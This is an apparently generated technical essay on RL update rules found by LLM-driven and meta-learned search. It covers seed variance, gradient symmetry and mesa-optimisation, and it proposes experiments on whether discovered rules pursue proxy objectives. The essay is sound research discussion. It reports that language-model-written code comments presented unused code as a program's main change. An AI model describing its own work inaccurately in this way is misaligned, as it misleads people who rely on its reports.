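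The best programs had a higher average return than the starting code on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain was 39.8% for SAC, 83.6% for PPO and 32.1% for DQN.

#### Variation between seeds

Some of the largest gains came from one or two successful runs. The table gives the return for each of the three seeds. The first four tasks use a robot arm trained with SAC, and the last uses a hopping robot trained with PPO.

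| Task | Starting code | Best program found | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 7, 10, 4 | 3, 2,887, 4 | 141 times as high |
| Push | 6, 5, 5 | 240, 4,459, 776 | 363 times as high |
| Insert a peg | 26, 5, 3,425 | 4,607, 3, 4,617 | +167% |
| Open a door | 3,621, 3,445, 1,652 | 381, 4,482, 4,437 | +7% |
| Hopper | 2,128, 1,510, 2,122 | 3,575, 3,444, 3,557 | +84% |

In pick and place, the new program learned the task with one seed and failed with the other two. On Hopper, every run with the new program beat every run with the old one. On Mountain Car, where a DQN agent must drive out of a valley, the new program averaged −178.6 over three seeds in one test, but −144.9 over ten seeds. Eight of those ten runs reached the goal, which the starting code never did.

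#### A stronger starting point

The gains also depended on the quality of the starting code. Li and colleagues repeated the SAC search on nine tasks, starting from well-known open-source versions of the algorithm. All nine averages rose again, but the median gain was only 2.6%, compared with 20.1% on the same tasks with their own starting code. Six of the nine gains were smaller than the typical variation between seeds.

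Some of the earlier improvement therefore only made up for weak starting code. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the search raised the return of Li and colleagues' own SAC from 5,094 to 9,054, but the open-source version scored 11,002 without any search. On four of the nine tasks, the program evolved from their own code scored lower than the unmodified open-source version.

#### The same change in most programs

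Of the 17 best SAC programs, 16 replaced the critic's squared error with a robust loss, one that limits the influence of large errors. So did all five PPO programs and three of the four DQN programs. The Huber loss is a common example:

loss = ½e² if |e| ≤ δ, and δ(|e| − ½δ) otherwise

With δ = 1, an error e of 10 gives a loss of 9.5, whereas half the squared error is 50. More importantly, the slope is 1 instead of 10, so one badly wrong target changes the critic much less. Bootstrapped targets are often badly wrong early in training, which may be why this helps.

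The searches did not share results, so the recurrence is evidence that robust losses are useful. But the same language model wrote the programs in every search, and it may have included the Huber loss so often partly because the loss was already a standard technique, used in the original DQN.

Li and colleagues also tested four of the SAC programs on tasks other than their own. Three beat the starting code on six or seven of eight new tasks, but the fourth, from a walking task, did so on only two. It changes the agent's training at fixed step counts, whereas one of the successful programs uses the fraction of training completed. Li and colleagues suggest this explains the fourth program's weaker results, but the programs differ in other ways too. Replacing the fixed counts and repeating the test would check the explanation.

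### Searching without the usual parts

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* describes a search for complete update rules. To encourage unfamiliar ideas, the researchers banned actor-critic methods, bootstrapped values and the prediction errors that usually train them. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus each wrote candidates in two separate searches of ten generations. Every candidate trained 25 agents, five in each of five environments, and one generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs.

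The two best rules came from GPT-5.2. In the better-documented one, CG-FPD, the agent learns to predict how its actions affect its internal representation of the environment. It simulates many short action sequences, scores them by predicted reward and repeatedly refines the best. It then trains its policy to choose the first action of the best sequences. The other rule, DF-CWP-CP, also plans with a learned model and gives less weight to low-confidence predictions.

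The table shows average returns over five seeds. The search used the first three environments but not the last two. The version of SAC compared here works only with continuous actions.

| Environment | PPO | SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −128.1 | – | −105.8 | −108.7 |
| Acrobot | −63.5 | – | −90.6 | −78.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,579 | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer | 95.0 | 87.8 | 247.5 | 219.8 |
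| Walker2d | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |

The new rules did very well on Swimmer and poorly on Walker2d, so neither is a general replacement for PPO or SAC. The scores also record each agent's best performance during training. In most environments, performance rose and fell, and agents often finished below their best. The search chose rules by their peak scores too, so it did not select for stability.

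The researchers describe both rules as new combinations of known mechanisms. CG-FPD refines its plans with the cross-entropy method, a standard technique that repeatedly samples new plans near the best ones so far. The language model's instructions had ruled out cross-entropy methods, so the search did not fully enforce its restrictions.

### What a reader can check

A reader can compare each line of a program with what its designers intended, but also has to find out which lines run. The best program that Li and colleagues found for Lunar Lander includes code that adapts the discount factor early in training. The model's comments list this as one of the program's improvements, but the code is in a branch that never runs with DQN. In three of the four DQN programs, the comments present unused code as the main change.

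Reading a discovered program can also explain a disappointing score. The SAC program for Ant improved on its starting code by only 1.4%, and three of its five components were unchanged. This suggested that the task still had room for improvement and that the search had found too little of it. When Li and colleagues started again from open-source code, they found a program that improved on it by 27.3%.

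How well agents will learn is much harder to predict from the code. In the PPO program for Hopper, one term has the wrong sign, so it penalises randomness instead of encouraging it. This could make the agent explore too little, but the program produced the consistent improvement shown earlier. Its other components had changed too, so the result doesn't show that the reversed sign helped. Testing that would require correcting the sign and training new agents.

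One of the language-model rules in Goldie and colleagues' comparison is another example. It replaces PPO's drift function with

drift = max(0, A × [½x² − log(1 + ½x²)]), where x = (log ρ)/0.2

The expression in square brackets is never negative, so the drift is zero whenever the advantage is negative. The rule therefore doesn't limit how far an agent can reduce the probability of an action that looks bad. For an advantage of 1, it starts pushing the probability back down when the ratio passes about 1.19. This is nearly the reverse of LPO, which protects actions that look bad and keeps raising the probability of those that look good. Both drift functions meet the conditions of mirror learning, and both trained agents successfully in environments that the outer loop had not used.

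Readable rules do make such questions easier to test, because a researcher can change one mechanism and leave the rest alone, whereas Luo could not isolate the part of Disco103's persistent state that mattered. In the original experiments with CG-FPD, for example, adding a conventional value estimate to the end of each imagined plan made results more consistent between seeds but lowered the best scores in all three reported environments. In Lunar Lander, the best score fell from 241 to 195. Finding this out required training new agents, even though every line of the rule was readable.

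## Whether a discovered rule has an objective of its own

The "objective" of a discovered rule can mean any of four things:

- the outer objective, which is the return that the outer loop maximises, plus any extra terms its designers added
- the inner objective, which is the loss or target that the rule gives the agent
- a function of the agent's parameters that the updates climb, if there is one
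- whatever the trained agent goes on pursuing when conditions change

In the toy example, the agent's target is η, its updates descend ½(θ − η)², and with enough training it ends at η. These three senses of "objective" therefore agree, and only the outer objective, whose best value is 3, can differ. With a neural-network rule, all four may differ. For Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the outer objective is written in the designers' code and researchers can print out the targets, but they have to run tests to find out what the updates descend and where training ends.

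### When an update follows a gradient

Suppose that an agent has two parameters and its update moves them in the direction u = (u₁, u₂). If u is the gradient of some function f, then u₁ is the slope of f along θ₁ and u₂ is its slope along θ₂. For a smooth function, the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so

∂u₁/∂θ₂ = ∂²f/∂θ₁∂θ₂ = ∂u₂/∂θ₁

With more parameters, the same condition must hold for every pair, which means the matrix of the update's derivatives must be symmetric. If it is symmetric throughout the parameter space, a suitable f exists.

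The update u = (θ₂, θ₁) passes this test, and the function it climbs is θ₁θ₂. The update u = (θ₂, −θ₁) fails, because the two derivatives are 1 and −1. Starting from (1, 0), very small steps of this update carry the parameters clockwise around the origin and back to where they began. If every step climbed the same function, its value would be higher at the end of the circle than at the start, which is impossible because they are the same point.

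A rule can reduce a definite loss at every update and still fail the test, because the target may change with the agent. Bootstrapping is an example. Suppose that state A always leads to state B, after which the episode ends, and that the agent stores one value for each. The expected updates are

u_A = r_A + γv_B − v_A

u_B = r_B − v_B

Each update follows the gradient of a squared error if its target is held fixed. But the derivative of u_A with respect to v_B is γ, while the derivative of u_B with respect to v_A is 0, because only A's update depends on the other state's value. These derivatives differ unless γ is 0, so no single function has these updates as its gradient. The values still converge to the correct ones, B's first and then A's.

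Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, note that this kind of bootstrapping, called temporal-difference learning, does not in general follow a gradient. It still converges under standard conditions if the value estimates are linear and the data come from the agent's current policy, but it can diverge with neural networks.

### The policy gradient fails the test too

The main result of Nota and Thomas concerns the policy. If an agent's objective is the discounted return from the start of an episode, the true gradient is

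E[sum over t of γᵗ × G_t × ∇log π(a_t|s_t)]

where G_t is the discounted return from step t onward. Most implementations discount the rewards inside G_t but leave out the factor γᵗ in front, as does the simple policy gradient introduced at the beginning. Nota and Thomas proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

In their counterexample, an agent has to make two correct choices in a row to earn a reward of 1. It makes them with probabilities p₁ and p₂, each controlled by its own parameter. The expected update without the factor is

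u₁ = γp₁(1 − p₁)p₂

u₂ = p₁p₂(1 − p₂)

With both probabilities at one half and γ = 0.9, the derivative of u₁ with respect to θ₂ is 0.05625, while the derivative of u₂ with respect to θ₁ is 0.0625. Restoring the factor would multiply u₂ by 0.9 and make the two derivatives equal.

The agent in this example still learns both choices. In another example, it learns the worst possible policy. The discount factor is 0, and a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action 1 in every state. In the first state, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 loses 1. In the second state, action 1 earns 4 less than action 2 immediately, but the rewards from then on add up to 98 instead of −98. The usual update is

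2p(1 − p) − 4p(1 − p) = −2p(1 − p)

This is always negative, so p falls towards 0 and the total reward towards −99. The true gradient for a discount of 0 depends only on the first reward, and the gradient of the undiscounted return depends on all of them. Following either gradient would have led the agent to choose action 1. The usual update gives full weight to the immediate loss in the second state but no weight to the much larger gain that follows.

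A discount of 0 is extreme, and the proof covers only the plain update with fresh data, which algorithms such as PPO modify in other ways. But leaving out the factor is common. Nota and Thomas reviewed the papers for eight well-known algorithms, including A2C, PPO and SAC, and found that only one acknowledged the omission. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) accepts their result and treats the usual update as a biased approximation of the gradient of the undiscounted return.

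Hand-designed rules therefore often do not follow the gradient of any objective function, and it would not be unusual if a discovered rule did not either. LPG is not guaranteed to have such a function. Oh and colleagues found that its predictions converged in grid worlds, but this does not show that it has an objective, because the values in the bootstrapping example also converge.

Researchers could test a discovered rule for symmetry without computing the whole matrix of derivatives, J. They would pick two random directions in parameter space, a and b, and check whether a·(Jb) equals b·(Ja). Neither the published analysis of LPG nor Luo's audit of Disco103 reports such a test. Disco103 would be harder to test because its updates also depend on its persistent state and on stored experience. Even if it passed with both held fixed, its updates might follow the gradient of a different function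 later in the agent's lifetime.

### Does a discovered rule count as a mesa-optimiser?

The symmetry test concerns the path of the updates, whereas the theory of mesa-optimisation concerns whether a trained system itself carries out a search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. This definition depends on how the system works rather than what it achieves. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

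"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training process the base optimiser and its criterion the base objective. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimiser and the criterion it uses in its own search the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective only has to lead to good results during training, so the two may differ elsewhere.

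Hubinger and colleagues explicitly set aside systems whose task is to produce optimisers, which they call meta-optimisers. An outer loop that discovers update rules is one of these. Its designers wanted a learning algorithm, whereas mesa-optimisation occurs when training for some other task happens to produce a network that searches. A discovered rule is therefore a learned optimiser, but not of the kind they were concerned with. Their definition can still be applied to each part of the system:

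| Part | Does it search? | Does it contain an objective for that search? |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen rule network of LPG or Disco103 | Nobody has shown that it does. It turns experience into targets. | None identified |
| The rule network together with the agent's gradient steps | Yes, through the agent's parameters | A target for each update, which changes as the agent does |
| A policy network trained by the rule | Nobody has shown that it does | None identified |
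| An agent trained with CG-FPD | Yes, through imagined sequences of actions | Predicted reward, written in the rule's code |

The rule network and the gradient steps together come closest to a learned optimiser with its own objective, but people wrote the gradient steps and the outer loop learned only the targets. Hubinger and colleagues call this hard-coded optimisation and suggest it could make mesa-optimisers less likely, because a network gains less from learning to search if search is already built in. The inner and outer objectives could still differ, since nobody specifies the targets directly.

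They considered memory-based systems such as RL² the closest that existing research had come to producing mesa-optimisers. They expected memory to make learned search easier, especially memory that lasts across episodes, which they described as hypothetical at the time. Disco103's rule has a memory that lasts for an agent's whole lifetime. In Luo's experiments, this memory mostly reflected the size of the rewards, which looks more like record-keeping than search, but the experiments were not designed to detect search.

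An agent can also behave as though it had an objective without searching for anything. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for the objective an observer would infer from a system's actions. The main disagreement about discovered rules concerns this weaker sense, and is over whether an agent trained by the rule would keep following the rule's targets at the expense of return.

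### The case for treating the targets as instruments

The outer loop kept LPG's targets only because agents trained on them earned more return. On this view, a learned target is like a discount factor lowered to make training more reliable. It differs from the designer's objective, but calling it the agent's goal would be misleading. LPG also receives the reward at every step, so it has learned to turn rewards into useful targets, and those targets can change when the rewards do.

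A stronger, well-known claim in AI alignment is that reinforcement learning agents generally don't pursue reward itself. In a policy gradient update, reward affects the size and direction of the change to the agent's parameters. This strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and they need not represent reward. A robot rewarded for putting away rubbish may become very good at it without any tendency to press the button that delivers the reward. Selecting agents by how much reward they get doesn't change this, because it equally favours agents that pursue anything that always accompanied reward during training.

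The same reasoning applies to a discovered rule. The target π̂ controls how the policy changes, but the agent need not represent π̂ or act to increase it. An agent could therefore end up pursuing something that was correlated with the outer return and the inner target, rather than either of them.

One reply is that a simple training algorithm can produce a network that does respond to reward. Suppose that only the left of two levers gives a reward during training, and that the reward moves to the right lever after training ends. A network with no inputs will keep pulling the left lever, but a recurrent network like RL²'s, trained on such swaps, can change levers after a few failures. The same policy gradient method can train both. Another reply is that programs that plan by comparing predicted rewards do choose actions for their reward. Defenders of the argument limit it to methods without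 planning, but the recurrent network falls within that limit.

Part of this dispute comes from using one word for both the quantity that a training algorithm increases and the outcome that the trained policy seeks. With a discovered rule, it also matters whether training is still going on. A policy without memory, trained by LPG and then frozen, is like the network that keeps pulling the left lever. If LPG continues to update the policy, LPG and the policy together are more like the recurrent network, because new rewards still affect what the agent does.

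### The case for treating the targets as the agent's objective

Once a rule is frozen, return can affect the policy only through the targets. In a new environment, the policy will follow those targets even if they lead away from higher return. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that a mesa-optimiser's behaviour after training depends on its mesa-objective and no longer on the base objective.

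Simple systems already behave like this. Sorg's agents kept eating worms after fishing had become worthwhile, because a reward chosen for a shorter lifetime penalised fish. The loss in Evolved Policy Gradients usually did not take the reward as an input. In those tasks, if someone reversed the reward and nothing in the agent's observations revealed the change, the frozen loss would necessarily produce the same updates as before, and the agent would learn the old task however much return it lost.

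For rules that do receive the reward, the argument depends on whether discovery favours proxies, which are quantities that usually accompany return but differ from it. Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons to expect them. The first is that working out what leads to the base objective takes computation, which training can save the learned system by giving it a proxy that reliably leads there. For example, a cleaning robot might maximise the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It would clean well in training, but if it came across a potted plant, it might vacuum up the soil.

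The second reason is that training selects systems by their results. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The base objective rewards light. A system that maximises light and one that maximises button presses will both press the button as often as possible, so selecting by results can't separate them. The delay is evidence that the lamp earns the reward, but selection doesn't depend on whether a system has used that evidence. An outer loop likewise can't distinguish between two rules if their agents behave identically in every environment used for discovery.

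In slides on reward in natural agents such as people, de Font Reaulx describes a similar tension. A reward has to be simple enough to serve as a learning signal, but it is also supposed to be what the agent is trying to achieve. In a discovered rule, the outer loop selects the targets only for their role as a learning signal, so whether they are also what the agent is trying to achieve is an empirical question.

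Both sides agree on how the updates work. Whether a rule has an objective of its own may vary between rules. If a rule never receives the reward, the agent will follow the rule's targets regardless of any change in reward that the agent can't observe. For LPG and Disco103, the answer depends on whether their targets still favour return under conditions that discovery did not cover.

### Environments where target and return part

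An experiment needs environments in which following the target and maximising return lead to different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues provide a way to define such environments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They study agents that remain capable in new situations but pursue a proxy instead of the true goal. In their main illustration, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the corner.

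A level, meaning one maze, is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than C. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and moving the cheese elsewhere can make it distinguishing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that ordinary training can end with a policy that pursues a proxy if distinguishing levels are rare. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may stop at this policy. If 90% of later levels are distinguishing with C = 0.5, the policy can lose more than 0.45 on average.

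Their alternative is to have an adversary choose the levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary would select those mazes. They proved that a policy with nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret is nearly optimal on any later mixture of the same levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on a fixed mixture, but still produced some agents that followed the proxy.

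These theorems cover policies, not update rules, but an outer loop that averages return over its environments has the same weakness. GROOVE selects environments by regret, which might therefore make a rule rely less on proxies as well as improve its scores. But it estimates regret by comparing the rule with A2C, so it could miss a proxy that misleads A2C just as much.

### The deciding experiment

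Disco103 could be tested in this way. DiscoRL's unlabelled predictions have been found to track large upcoming rewards, so one possible proxy is a preference for large single rewards over many small ones. Suppose an agent can choose between a left door that leads to a single reward of 1 and a right door that leads to ten rewards of 0.08, or 0.8 in total. With almost no discounting, the left door is better both for return and for the proxy. Researchers would freeze the rule, train agents until they reliably chose the left door, and then raise the small rewards to 0.12. The right door would then have the higher return, at 1.2 in total, but the left door would still be better for the proxy.

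The agents would continue to train with the frozen rule. The researchers would record which door the agents chose and which door the rule's targets favoured. They would also make sure the agents tried both doors after the change, because an agent that never visits the right door can't learn that the door has improved.

| Agents' choice after the change | Door favoured by the targets | Interpretation |
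|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The targets still serve return |
| Left | Left | The agents follow the targets at the expense of return |
| Left | Right | The old habit has not yet worn off |
| Neither reliably | Either | The rule has failed to train the agents, which is not evidence of another goal |

Agents trained with A2C in the same network would serve as a comparison. If they also stayed with the left door, the task would be a more likely cause than anything in Disco103. Some new agents should start training after the change, so that they have no old habit to unlearn. To find out whether a finished policy pursues the proxy or the return, the researchers would have to switch off its training and test it where the two lead to visibly different behaviour, as when the cheese is moved away from the corner. Testing rules from several discovery runs would show whether a preference was a general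 result of the method or an accident of one run.

If agents kept choosing the left door while the targets favoured it, the rule would have an objective in the behavioural sense. This behaviour would not show that the rule or the agent searches for ways to achieve that objective, so it would not establish that either is a mesa-optimiser.

### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to have done this with a discovered neural-network rule. The closest is Luo's experiment with reversed rewards in Catch, in which Disco103 agents ended up pursuing the newly rewarded outcome but took longer than A2C agents. Their score averaged 0.709 over the whole period after the change, compared with 0.897 for A2C, although both finished at about 1. The delay could mean that the targets favoured the old outcome for a while. It could also come from Disco103's store of old experience, since A2C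 trains only on new experience. Luo did not compare the targets with return, and these explanations can't be separated using the scores alone.

Other experiments in the same audit concern another possible proxy, the end-of-episode signal. Luo hid this signal from agents playing Catch while the game continued to reset. Disco103 agents still scored 0.997, but A2C agents fell from 0.996 to 0.001. When Luo then added false signals every 7, 29 or 100 steps, Disco103 agents scored at least 0.996 in every case. Their success on this game therefore didn't depend on accurate end-of-episode signals. However, the experiments didn't include an environment where ending episodes early lowered the score, so they didn't test whether the agents would favour the signal over return.

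Most studies of learned rewards have tested transfer, but not in cases where the learned reward and the task favour different behaviour. Zheng and colleagues, for example, changed the agent and its controls but not the objects it could collect. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) trained PPO agents on rewards from a learned network and found that these agents succeeded more often than agents trained on the task's own sparse rewards. The improvement carried over to unseen tasks, but these came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so a proxy that worked in training would probably have worked on them too.

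The two-door experiment would not require another compute-intensive discovery run, because Disco103's weights are public. The harder part is finding a plausible proxy to test, because a rule that passes with one proxy could still fail with another.
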